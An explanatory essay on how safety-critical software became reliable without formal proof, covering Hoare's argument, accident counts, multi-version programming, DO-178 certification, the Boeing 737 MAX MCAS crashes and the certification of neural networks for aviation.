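In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Tony Hoare (1996), a computer scientist at Oxford, tried to explain why 20 years of gloomy predictions about software had turned out wrong. He was addressing a conference on formal methods, a field that had grown partly because of those predictions. By crude estimates, professionally written programs reached customers with 1 to 10 errors per 1,000 lines, so a program of a million lines would contain 1,000 to 10,000 errors, any of which could in principle disrupt the whole system. Yet telephone exchanges ran continuously on tens of millions of lines, and programmers made thousands of changes to them every year, even though hardly anyone had proved such software correct.

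Hoare gave much of the credit to management. Well-run projects held a review at every stage, from the first plan to the test results. Designers had to explain why a design would work and rework it if their colleagues were not convinced. The best engineers reviewed every part of the specification, so a large team benefited from their judgment. He thought extra effort helped most at the start, when developers study what the customer needs and where the product will operate.

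Hoare accepted that tests can reveal errors but never show that none remain. He argued that testing a product in a factory is a way of testing the production line. When a part fails, engineers look for the cause in the process and correct it. When software fails a test, managers should likewise examine the methods and skills that let the mistake through. Hoare recommended designing more tests than anyone had time to run and picking some at random at the last minute, so that programmers could not tailor the code to the tests. Testing can therefore improve how software is developed, a benefit that calculations based on failure-free hours leave out, but it does not produce a failure rate.

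Hoare still concluded that research on proof had improved ordinary programming, even though few programmers proved anything. For example, programmers once used "jumps" freely to move from one part of a program to another, which made the code hard to follow. A theorem showed that any task could be programmed without jumps, and this helped persuade IBM's managers to make the cleaner style company policy.

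### Errors that hardly ever matter

Debugging works surprisingly well, given that correcting a mistake doesn't change the habits that produced it. Hoare suggested that errors are like two kinds of mosquito. Programmers swat the ones that bite at once, and users can live with the much larger number that hardly ever bite. Most people use even a general-purpose program in a few standard ways, so once programmers have corrected the errors that affect those uses, users seldom meet new ones.

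In a mature system, a newly discovered error might be so obscure that it would not be expected to recur for 5,000 years. If users discover 100 such errors a year, the program contains roughly

100 × 5,000 = 500,000 errors.

Fixing each error as it turned up would take 1,000 years to remove a fifth of the 500,000. That total is plausible, because a system of 50 million lines with 10 errors per 1,000 lines would contain the same number.

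A telephone company can correct errors after users run into them, because it can put up with 100 obscure failures a year. This approach suits safety-critical software less well, because the first encounter with an error may kill someone. Repairs can also introduce new defects. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) cites a US study of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998. Faulty software caused 242 of them, and in 192 of those cases the manufacturer had introduced the defect while changing existing software.

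### Spare capacity and restarts

A civil engineer who has calculated the worst load on a beam makes the beam at least twice as strong as that load requires. Cheap memory and fast processors let programmers add a similar margin by reserving more storage than the program should ever need, avoiding clever shortcuts, and checking again for conditions that another part of the program has already ruled out. Some systems run "audits", which look for implausible records and reset them to safe values. Hoare reports that audits lengthened the average time between crashes from hours to months.

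Hoare estimated that less than 20% of the code in a large system ever runs in normal testing and use, and suggested that this amounts to a safety factor of five. Aviation guidance is much stricter about unused code and requires developers to remove or justify it. Hoare also acknowledged that resetting a record may be harmless in a telephone exchange but dangerous in air traffic control, and that protective measures sometimes cause catastrophes. Ariane 5 broke up less than three months after the conference because its guidance units followed a rule to shut down after an error.

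The last defence is to restart the whole system, which clears whatever has gone wrong. The failure of a Patriot battery in 1991 shows how much this depends on people. The battery missed an incoming missile because its software converted clock time in two slightly different ways, and the discrepancy grew the longer the system ran. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and would have removed the discrepancy. The army had warned users about very long runs, but officials assumed that nobody would run a battery for long enough to lose a target. This one had been running for more than 100 hours, and the discrepancy had reached about a third of a second. Corrected software arrived the day after the failure.

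In September 2004, a countdown timer reached zero and shut down the system that air traffic controllers near Los Angeles used to talk to aircraft. The FAA knew about the fault and had ordered a restart every 30 days, but staff had not carried it out. The backup system failed within a minute of starting. According to the National Research Council, aircraft came too close to each other at least five times, and only their onboard collision-avoidance systems, which were separate from the systems that had failed, prevented a collision.

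### Few deaths

Hoare's evidence that software had become safe came from MacKenzie's count of computer-related deaths. Hoare wrote that computers had played a part in several thousand deaths, but that software errors accounted for only ten or so, mostly from miscalculated radiation doses. But in *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie estimated 1,100 computer-related deaths by the end of 1992, give or take 1,000. The margin is wide because a stricter definition would remove most of these deaths, and unreported cases could nearly double the total.

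| Main cause | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Interaction between people and computers | 988, plus "tens" of cancer patients who received too little radiation |
| Physical faults, mostly radio interference | 48 |
| Software error | 30 (28 from the Patriot failure, 2 from the Therac-25) |
| Unclear | 9 |

Hoare's mistake does not affect his main point, because ten and 30 are both small numbers. But MacKenzie had no figures for how many hours people had spent flying in computerised aircraft or working near robots, so he could not convert the count of deaths into a rate that would show how dangerous any of these activities was. A later collection, Sycofyllos and Enoiu's *Data Set* (2021), lists 73 fatal accidents between 1978 and 2014 in which software was a crucial factor, or about two a year while the use of computers grew enormously. *Data Set* relies on public reports, mainly from the newsletter that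 MacKenzie had also used, and warns that its list is incomplete.

MacKenzie found the low number of deaths puzzling because software so often failed when people first used it. The computer scientist David Benson had asked on electronic bulletin boards for an example of a real-time system that worked adequately the first time people other than its developers put it to real use. He received one suggestion, which others disputed. MacKenzie concluded that conservative design almost certainly explained the low number of deaths. Engineers had been slow to give computers control of dangerous machinery, and had added interlocks, backups and containment that limited the harm when the computers failed.

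If he is right, Hoare was explaining the wrong thing. The blog post *How did software get so reliable without proof?* (2020), which borrows Hoare's title, similarly argues that the systems, rather than the software, became reliable, and that Hoare overlooked the operators who keep them running. Hoare's paper mentions operators only as a source of error.

### Caution and slow change

Leveson had also credited restraint for the small number of accidents. MacKenzie argued that if systems are safe because their designers believe computers are dangerous, a "self-negating prophecy", then researchers have to make software safer without convincing anyone that it is safe. A good safety record encourages designers to remove the protection that produced it. Leveson reported that some engineers had already decided that hardware backups were not worth their cost or, in aircraft, their weight.

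Civil aviation has a more durable source of caution in its slow pace of change. Rushby observes that airliners are much alike, with 10 or 20 years between major innovations, so each generation of software builds up a long record before designers attempt the next. For example, 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year would accumulate 45 million hours in 15 years. If a particular failure never occurred in that time, engineers could be 95% confident that its rate was below about one in 15 million hours. That falls far short of showing a rate of one in a billion hours, but it is much more than any test programme could show before the aircraft entered service. The record applies to the next generation only to the extent that the new software and its use resemble the old.

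One way to test this explanation is to check Leveson's prediction that the risk would grow as restraint faded. The two collections of accidents aren't enough to settle the question, because neither records how much people used the machines.

### People as the backup

Daniels, who with Tudor criticised the use of reliability statistics for software, has noted that airliners also had pilots who could take over when the automation failed. A pilot is unlikely to share the automation's programming errors, whereas a second computer might. Having pilots as a backup allowed designers to introduce automation whose loss would be a nuisance rather than a disaster.

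People are less dependable when the computer seems to be working. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Its computer system had correctly tracked the aircraft as climbing, but the crew believed it was descending towards them. The crew of a less computerised ship, the *Sides*, recognised that the aircraft was no threat. MacKenzie cites Gene Rochlin's argument that people understand a situation better when they have to piece the information together themselves. Two ships are a very small sample, and the *Vincennes* crew was also fighting several small boats at the time.

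An old precaution can even become a hazard. Staff at a hospital in North Staffordshire, England, had always made a manual correction when they planned a certain kind of radiation therapy. In 1982 the hospital introduced planning software that already included the correction. The software did its calculations correctly, but the staff did not realise the correction was included and continued to make it themselves. About 1,000 patients received too little radiation before anyone noticed in 1991.

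The National Research Council worried that more automation would leave people less able to step in. If a highly automated air traffic system failed, controllers might face more aircraft, flying closer together, than they could handle. Human backup may therefore help explain the early record but give later, more automated systems less protection.

### Two reactor shutdown systems

Nuclear engineers could not count on an operator to react in time to every emergency, so they had to decide how far to trust the software. Those at Darlington in Ontario and Sizewell B in England reached different conclusions.

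Darlington's owner, Ontario Hydro, was the first Canadian utility to get a licence for a fully computerised shutdown system, the simple 6,000-line program that Leveson approved of. Her essay, reprinted by IEEE PSES, describes how the system's designers carried over safety principles from earlier shutdown systems without software. They also added self-checks and watchdog timers, hardware devices that act if the software stops sending a regular signal. Even so, the Canadian regulator required a line-by-line inspection of the code before licensing the plant.

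By Hoare's crude estimate, a program of that size would contain between 6 and 60 errors when its developers thought it was finished. That was a good reason to inspect it, and it was small enough to inspect. At an assumed 50 lines a day, one team could read 6,000 lines in 120 working days. The same team would need 2,000 working days, or about eight years, to read Sizewell B's 100,000 lines.

The British therefore relied less on the software. Besides settling for the claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, they provided a separate protection system that contained no software. Suppose, for illustration, that a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once a year, and that each system fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both will fail together once in

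1,000 × 1,000 = 1 million years,

which is about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour of operation. That is lower than aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure, although each system only has to meet a target that testing can support.

The calculation again assumes that the two systems fail independently. A programming error cannot affect a system that has no program, but both systems could still fail together if they relied on the same faulty sensor, or if their designers shared a mistaken idea of when the reactor needed to shut down. Inspecting the code might not reveal such a mistake either.

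### Software as its own backup

An outside backup costs money and adds weight, so some designers hoped that software could provide its own. They would have separate teams write several versions of a program from the same specification, run them side by side and take a majority vote. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, show why this is attractive. Suppose that three versions each give a wrong answer once in a million inputs. The vote fails only if at least two are wrong on the same input. There are three possible pairs, so if the versions fail independently, the probability is about

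3 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 3 × 10⁻¹² per input.

At one input a second, this comes to about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without the assumption of independence, the figure could be anywhere between zero and about one in 100.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. Programmers working separately wrote 27 versions, and the researchers ran each on a million inputs. The average version failed on about 700 of them. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on no more than about 170 inputs, but they did so on 1,255. Butler and Finelli report that the results ruled out independence with 99% confidence, and that other researchers later found the same in their own experiments.

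Across all possible groups of three versions, a majority vote would still have cut the average failure rate about 19-fold. If the versions had failed independently, the reduction would have been more than 470-fold. One reason for the gap is that separate programmers can make equivalent mistakes, particularly on the difficult parts of a problem.

Supporters of multi-version programming objected that the programmers were students and that the experiment had not followed the strict development procedures they recommended. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had never claimed that multiple versions were useless. Their reply is fair, but the objection is also partly fair. More experienced teams with better procedures might share fewer mistakes, though it is hard to show that they share few enough.

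Butler and Finelli illustrate this with three versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two of the three will fail together about 3 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour. Suppose instead that two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would still have a better than 90% chance of showing no joint failure, and the testers might believe the system is over 300 times safer than it is. An experiment can therefore expose shared failures when they are common, but it can't show that they are rare enough for an airliner.

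Even complete independence between programmers would not address the most common cause of software accidents, which is flawed requirements. All the versions follow the same specification, so if its requirements are wrong, they can all give the same dangerous answer.

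## What the record of airliner software shows

Airliners provide the best test of these explanations because they have depended on critical software for decades and investigators publish detailed reports on crashes. More than 22,000 certified jets were in service in 2014. Daniels observed in *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014) that nobody had attributed the loss of a jet in passenger service to software failure, which he found comforting but surprising.

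Software has also prevented crashes. Half of all aviation deaths once came from disoriented crews flying working aircraft into the ground or a mountainside. A warning system that only software makes possible has largely eliminated these accidents. Rushby considers it the most significant recent improvement in aircraft safety.

### One record, several explanations

The record can't show which practice kept accidents rare. The companies that followed DO-178B also analysed hazards, had long experience, changed their designs slowly and relied on pilots to take over when automation failed. Any of these, or the standard itself, could explain the good record.

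Graydon and Holloway discuss this problem for safety standards in general in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*. Careful developers might both follow a standard and build safe software, even if the standard did nothing to make the software safer. Nobody has measured how closely compliance and safety correlate, and doing so would be hard because serious accidents are rare, different aircraft followed different editions of the guidance, and stories of lenient assessors suggest that the guidance was not applied evenly.

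With data on defects, researchers could compare projects that differed in only one practice, but companies do not publish it. Daniels knew of no public evidence of the defect rate in level A software, or of any difference in defect rates between the five levels.

Outside firms rarely get to examine aircraft software, but they did for the C-130J, a military transport aircraft, because Britain was buying it and wanted extra checks on its code. They used static analysis, which looks for errors without running the program. Andy German published results in 2003 and reported no significant difference in the rate of anomalies between level A and level B code.

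The small gap between levels A and B is weaker evidence against DO-178B than it seems. The two levels have almost the same objectives, so the gap might be small even if the standard worked very well. Comparing level A with level D, or with software developed under no standard, would be more informative.

Sources also disagree about whether the code had been fully verified before it was analysed. Daniels, who led one of the teams, recalled in a mailing-list message, *Thorough Test Suite?* (2019), that schedule pressure had forced them to analyse most of the code before full DO-178B verification, although he allowed that some of it might have been fully verified. If he is right, the results cannot show how well that verification works. Praxis Critical Systems' brochure *SPARK* instead reports that the analysis found safety-critical errors in code already certified to level A. Daniels has the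 advantage of first-hand knowledge, and Praxis was promoting SPARK, the programming language that did best in the analysis.

Anomaly rates differed far more by programming language than by software level. Daniels remembers about 500 anomalies per 1,000 lines in the worst program, written in C, and 4 per 1,000 in the mission computer's SPARK code. Different teams wrote these programs for different purposes, so the language may not explain the whole gap. The worst program's design did not match its requirements, and its code did not match the design.

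### The probability of perfection

DO-178's objectives are about correctness, but aviation's safety targets are failure rates. Rushby calls this a conundrum, because it is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures.

His answer builds on work by Littlewood, Strigini and Antonia Bertolino and uses the probability of perfection, the degree of belief that a piece of software will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. Perfect software meets the requirements its developers should have written, while correct software meets the ones they did write. In his slides *Explaining Software Certification*, Rushby suggests imagining all the programs that similar teams might have produced for the same job, with the same amount of checking. The probability of perfection is the share of those programs that are perfect.

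Software is either perfect or imperfect, so the chance that it fails on a given demand is

P(failure) = P(perfect) × P(failure if perfect) + P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect).

Perfect software never fails, which makes the first product zero. This leaves

P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect).

If assessors can put an upper limit on each of these two probabilities, the chance of failure is at most the product of the limits. For example, if a program has at most a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, and an imperfect one would fail at most once in 1,000 demands, the chance of failure is at most 1 in 100,000 per demand.

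Assessors have to be careful when they multiply the two numbers, because their beliefs about them may be connected. Someone who learned that a program was imperfect might also conclude that its developers were careless and that it would fail often. Rushby's simple version assumes that assessors can separate the two beliefs.

Nuclear and aviation regulators avoid this difficulty by each fixing one of the numbers at its worst value.

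| Industry | Chance that the software is imperfect | Chance that imperfect software fails | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear protection | Assumed to be 1 | Typically below 10⁻³ per demand | Random testing |
| Civil aviation | Must be below 10⁻⁹ | Assumed to be 1 | Development and checking under DO-178 |

Both industries therefore ignore some useful evidence. Nuclear developers check their software carefully but get no credit for it in this calculation. If regulators accepted that careful development cut the chance that the software is imperfect to 1 in 10, testing would have to show only a failure rate below 1 in 100 demands. For 99% confidence, that would take about 460 failure-free demands instead of 4,600.

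Aircraft makers carry out extensive system and flight testing, but under DO-178 this testing doesn't count as evidence for the software. The case for the software's safety therefore depends entirely on how likely it is to be imperfect. Taken literally, aviation's assumption means that at most one in a billion programs developed to level A would ever fail catastrophically.

### Incidents short of a crash

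Rushby doubts that DO-178B achieves anything close to this, because software had already contributed to several serious events.

| Date | Aircraft | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | Airbus A340, Hong Kong to London | Two engines lost power while some fuel tanks were nearly empty |
| August 2005 | Boeing 777, near Perth, Australia | A unit that supplies flight data failed and upset the aircraft in flight |
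| October 2008 | Airbus A330, near Learmonth, Australia | A sudden upset caused serious injuries |
| May 2009 | Boeing 747, Johannesburg | False signals led the slats, which add lift at low speed, to retract during take-off |

Near Perth, a Boeing 777's data unit used readings from an accelerometer that had already failed. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. Daniels took this as a sign that airliners had depended less on their automation than people supposed. He worried that crews were becoming less able to cope when automation failed, citing the 2009 Colgan Air and Air France crashes.

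The A340 had two fuel computers, each with its own backup, and the system gave control to whichever computer seemed healthier. When both had faults, the system selected one that could no longer send its commands, and it kept the backups switched off because it had not registered both main computers as failed. The crew discovered the low fuel and diverted to Amsterdam. Rushby uses this as an example of software that was correct but imperfect.

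The software in these incidents had run for far less than a billion hours, so Rushby estimated that recent flight software failed about once in 10⁷ hours, or perhaps more often. He thought it plausible that system and flight testing kept the chance of failure below 10⁻³ for imperfect software. He could then work backwards to the chance that level A software is imperfect:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴.

On this estimate, about one level A program in 10,000 is imperfect. That would be a remarkable achievement, but the overall failure rate would still be 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 100 times the limit for catastrophic failures.

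The estimate is very rough because Rushby did not count flight hours and the figure of 10⁻³ is a judgment. If testing kept the chance of failure below only 10⁻², the chance of imperfection would have to be 10⁻⁵ to give the same overall rate. None of the four events destroyed an aircraft, so the rate of catastrophic failures may have been lower than 10⁻⁷. In the slides, Rushby accepts that the absence of crashes caused by software supports a rate below 10⁻⁷, or even 10⁻⁸.

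### Confidence that grows with the fleet

The Airbus A320 family had flown about 10⁸ hours without a catastrophic software failure when Rushby prepared those slides. If nothing else is known about the software, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 50% chance of another 10⁸ hours without one. The chance of another 10⁹ hours without one is 10⁸ ÷ (10⁸ + 10⁹), or about 9%.

The probability of perfection can make up much of the difference. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, let *p* be the probability that the software is free of dangerous faults and *q* the chance that faulty software fails on any one flight. The probability of *n* flights without a failure is then

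*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

The second part shrinks as the number of flights grows, but the first part stays the same. If *p* is 99%, the fleet has at least a 99% chance of operating for its whole life without a catastrophic software failure, however many flights it makes. This fits the FAA's wording for "extremely improbable", which covers the whole fleet's life, but it doesn't show that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹.

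The software still has a 1% chance of being faulty, in which case it might fail often. Flight tests give some protection against this. Rushby and colleagues found that if *p* is above 90%, a record of failure-free flights can support reasonable confidence that the software will reach a total of up to about ten times as many flights without a failure. If *p* is exactly 90%, the chance of reaching ten times as many is about 93%, even under the least favourable assumption about *q*.

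A thousand test flights could therefore support the first 10,000 flights. Those could support the first 100,000, and three more tenfold steps would reach 100 million. The A320 family had already made more than 62 million flights. Rushby and colleagues call this process "bootstrapping", and they believe it is the first scientific explanation of how software certification works in aviation.

The explanation is plausible, but nobody has measured *p* for level A software. If it is right, passengers on the earliest flights rely on the least evidence. Rushby says he has heard certifiers remark that they will wait a while before flying on a new type. Bootstrapping can protect people only if the industry reconsiders its confidence as soon as a failure occurs.

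### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, also a 737 MAX 8, crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reviews how Boeing had assessed the design.

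The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (when the wing meets the air at a steep angle). To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail.

Under its requirements, MCAS would move the stabilizer when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS would move the stabilizer again.

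The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS relied on only one. Indonesian investigators criticised this design and found that a replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was badly calibrated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The FAA's *737 RTS Summary* (2022) lists the reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated MCAS commands as the second.

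On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, the crew brought it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS started again. Later in the flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few commands.

A different crew had faced the same problem in the same aircraft on its previous flight. Their captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor, and they landed safely. On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right. The NTSB found that this crew had apparently used the cutout switches too. But the aircraft was still badly out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the control column. Shortly before the crash, they appear to have reconnected the motor. MCAS then acted again, and the nose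 dropped.

Boeing had classified an unintended MCAS command in normal flight as "major", which permits about one occurrence in 100,000 hours. It assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the stabilizer's movement, counter it and follow the runaway-stabilizer procedure. FAA guidance supported these assumptions.

Boeing tested how pilots would respond in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. It did not simulate the faulty sensor, which in real flights also triggered a stall warning that shook the control column, and alerts that the two pilots' displays disagreed on airspeed and altitude. The test pilots therefore had an easier problem than the three airline crews, who each responded differently. Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to cope with failed automation, which Daniels had warned about in 2014.

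A "catastrophic" rating would have required that no single failure could cause a catastrophe, and a design with one sensor could hardly have met that requirement. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, concluded that the "major" rating did not require Boeing to do a more rigorous analysis, according to extracts published by AirInsight.

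*Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), an article on the aviation commentator's site Satcom Guru, argues that the rating should have been "hazardous", one step higher. On earlier Boeing aircraft, pilots could stop a runaway stabilizer by moving the control column. MCAS overrode this protection, so pilots also had to use the electric trim switches within about three seconds.

During development, Boeing raised the limit on each MCAS command from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement. Accounts differ on how well it reassessed the hazard. One contributor to *Correctness by Construction* (2020), a mailing-list discussion, read a US congressional report as showing that Boeing had changed the conditions for activating MCAS without revisiting the risk. The NTSB says pilots repeated the simulator assessment after Boeing revised MCAS in March 2016, and the hazard rating stayed the same.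 These accounts may refer to different parts of the process.

In the same discussion, Ladkin cited a US government inspector's report that Boeing had known of a "hazardous" event in 2016 but used "statistical credit" to rate it "major". That rating put the software at assurance level C.

### Whether it was a software failure

Daniels and Tudor maintain that MCAS did what its requirements specified, but that the requirements were unsafe if a sensor failed. Daniels also thought Boeing's engineers had considered only a single activation of MCAS, rather than a series that could push the stabilizer to its limit. In his view, more software testing would not have helped. Testers check the code against the requirements, so a higher assurance level might not have helped much either.

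Bergstra and Burgess (2020), in *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm*, take the possibility of a software failure more seriously. They suggested four flaws in the software process that might have contributed, but as outsiders working from public information, they could not confirm them.

Much of the disagreement is about whether software engineering includes deciding what the software should do. If it does, MCAS was a software failure. If it begins only once the requirements are settled, the failure belongs to the engineers who designed the whole system. Passengers need software that is perfect in Rushby's sense, and MCAS seems to have been only correct, meaning that it met its requirements but the requirements were wrong.

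How safe the record looks also depends on the definition of software failure. Daniels's 2014 statement covered any "software failure", but in 2022 he and Tudor restricted it to software that failed "to implement its requirements correctly". The narrower wording excludes the 737 MAX crashes and two fatal runway overruns by A320s, at Warsaw in 1993 and São Paulo in 2007. At Warsaw, the software delayed the spoilers and reverse thrust because its requirements called for weight on both main landing gear legs.

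The narrower statement is useful evidence about coding and verification. DO-178B, or at least a set of practices that includes it, seems to keep coding errors from destroying airliners. But the narrower statement can't show that airliner software as a whole is safe.

Daniels and Tudor treat nearly 30 years of service as evidence that DO-178 has been sufficient for the software side of certification, even though they warn that service history can create too much confidence. Ladkin replied in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (2022) that their examples did not meet the conditions for using the statistical models they were criticising.

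### The A320 recall

The A320 family had one of the strongest records, but its software still needed an urgent correction in late 2025. On 30 October, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly lost altitude, injuring some people on board, and diverted to Tampa. Airbus announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation could corrupt data needed by the flight controls, and that about 6,000 aircraft might be affected. Regulators ordered airlines to fix the affected aircraft before carrying passengers again. Most needed only an earlier version of the software in one of their flight control computers, which took a few hours to install.

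The remedy suggests that the newer version was more vulnerable to corrupted data. The A320 family's long record came from many versions of the software, and, as Littlewood had warned, a change can make the earlier record a poor guide. The aviation industry also responded faster than it had in 2018. The MAX kept flying for more than four months after its first fatal crash, until a second led regulators to ground it. Airbus and the regulators acted on the A320 within a month of an event that killed nobody.

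Software changes may bring more such problems. Rushby noted that flight software had historically doubled in size every two years, or 32-fold in a decade. If the number of faults per 1,000 lines stayed the same, total faults would grow just as fast. New software can still make flying safer overall if it replaces something worse, as the ground-proximity warnings did.

### Experiments on the standards themselves

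Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA called the use of untested safety standards an "unplanned experiment" because people build systems first and learn later whether they are safe. They organised a workshop in Newcastle upon Tyne on 13 May 2014 to plan better experiments.

The participants first had to ask what it means for a standard to "work". A standard might reduce uncertainty about whether software is safe, prevent particular mistakes, or keep incompetent developers out of the business. It might also give certifiers enough leverage to demand a safer design, even if its detailed rules did little by themselves. Several participants thought the best teams would keep building safe software without any standard.

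Daniels proposed the most direct experiment. One team would verify an existing open-source program to level D. A second team would verify it to level C, then do the extra work for levels B and A. Researchers would compare the number of defects found with the effort spent. This would show how many more defects each level finds, but not whether the requirements were safe, since DO-178 takes the safety analysis as given.

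In *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, McDermid (2014) thought it was infeasible to link standards to accident rates. He proposed testing whether higher assurance levels reduce uncertainty more than lower ones. Experts could start by reviewing the standards on paper. If that looked promising, researchers could run an experiment, perhaps with students, and then study real company data. He suspected that some standards, such as one for European railway software, would fail the test.

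Rushby and colleagues wanted to find realistic values for the probability that software is free of faults. They proposed asking certifiers to imagine 100 systems that had met a particular group of objectives, and to estimate how many would ever fail because of a flaw those objectives should have caught. They also proposed looking at how many such systems had been in use without failing. But if the certifiers had all learned from the same good record, their estimates could all be wrong in the same way.

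Holloway and a colleague proposed finding out whether assessors had the skills to judge the arguments in a safety case, and other participants asked whether anyone could assess compliance with a standard in practice.

Graydon and Holloway expected that company data would be hard to get and that professional engineers would be hard to recruit as test subjects. They suggested that a trusted go-between could collect and anonymise the data, and that companies could let employees volunteer for experiments, as they already let employees review technical papers.

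It is unclear whether anyone carried out these experiments. When Daniels returned to the subject with Tudor in 2022, they cited no results from his proposal. They relied on the service record and on a 2018 trial with automotive software, in which researchers planted 48 errors in six functions. Checkers found all 48 whether they worked by hand, with an existing software tool, or with a tool based on formal methods. The formal tool, made by Tudor's company, also found an error that nobody had planted and cut checking time by 60 to 80%. The trial compared ways of finding errors rather than assurance levels, so it did not answer the workshop's main question.

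## Whether machine learning can meet the standards written for software

DO-178 assumes that people write down what software must do and then write code that does it. Developers of a neural network do only part of this work. They choose the network's structure and collect examples, and a training program then adjusts a large set of numbers called weights until the network's outputs fit the examples. The resulting code is short and simple. The weights, which nobody wrote, determine almost everything that matters about the network's behaviour.

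Regulators are first considering networks that developers train on the ground and then freeze, so they do not keep learning in flight. In *Certifying the Future*, Evans (2025) reports that Kyle Ford of the avionics maker Collins Aerospace explained on an industry panel that a frozen network gives the same output for the same input every time. It is like any other flight software in that respect, but it is difficult to show that its outputs are right.

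### A network that reads runway signs

*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that finds and reads airport signs in images from a camera on the front of an aircraft, and discusses three uses for it.

| Use | Assurance level |
|---|---|
| Show the signs to pilots, who still keep watch themselves | D |
| Warn the crew, or brake, if the aircraft is about to pass a holding sign without clearance | C |
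| Guide an aircraft that taxis by itself | A or B, depending on the type of aircraft |

Hazard analysis carries over to machine learning unchanged. Analysts ask what happens to the aircraft if the system misreads a sign, and the answer does not depend on whether a programmer wrote the function or a training program produced it.

In an earlier study, *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022), the same group (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel) went through DO-178C objective by objective. They concluded that planning, configuration control, quality assurance and contact with the authority work for a neural network at any level. Configuration control needs different tools, because ordinary version-control software is poorly suited to large collections of images. For the sign reader, the team kept the images on a separate server and tracked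 them through small text files. Independent review also works, although reviewers can learn little from reading the weights.

| Step in DO-178 | With a frozen neural network | Proposed substitute or addition |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Holds | None |
| Planning, configuration control, quality assurance | Holds | Version control for training data |
| High-level requirements | Holds in part | A defined operational design domain and requirements for the data |
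| Low-level requirements | Breaks | The trained network takes their place |
| Traceability | Breaks at the weights | Links from data requirements to individual images |
| Tests based on requirements | Holds | Bounds on the error for unseen inputs |
| Structural coverage | Easy to achieve, but uninformative | Robustness tests, proofs and monitors |

### Requirements, traces and coverage

Engineers can write a high-level requirement that the system must report the position and type of each sign, but they cannot write the low-level requirements that would normally follow, because nobody knows how to specify a sign in fog in terms of pixel values. This is why they use a neural network.

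Dmitriev and colleagues proposed treating the trained network itself as the low-level requirements. Its arithmetic is precise enough for programmers to turn into code, as they already do with engineering models. Developers could then trace the code to the network, but not the network to its purpose, because nobody can point to the weights that make it recognise a holding sign. The researchers also considered treating the weights as a data file, like a navigation database. DO-178C would then require developers to verify all the behaviour the file produces, which is impossible for a large network.

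The coverage rule fails because the program performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, and only the numbers change. One randomly chosen input can therefore run 100% of the code, so the measure no longer reveals missing tests or requirements. For example, a network whose training data contained no snow can still reach full coverage with its first test image.

These problems don't affect compliance at level D, because DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements or structural coverage at that level. Dmitriev and colleagues could therefore conclude that a network can meet all the level D objectives without new rules. Their conclusion is sound, but it depends heavily on how little level D requires. Level C has more than twice as many objectives, and the additional ones include most of those that a network cannot meet in the usual way.

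### Data in place of requirements

If examples determine what a network does, developers have to specify the examples. They start with the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is specified to work. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term more narrowly, for the conditions that the learned component must handle. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers use a description of these conditions to check whether their data is complete and representative. The description also helps them decide what the component should do outside those conditions.

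For the sign reader, the team required images from three airports, in four kinds of weather, at four times of day, from three ranges of distance, three of camera height and three of sideways offset. That gives

3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 combinations.

The developers tagged each image with the requirements it meets, so software can search the tags for gaps. This restores a form of traceability from requirements to data, but not to the model's weights.

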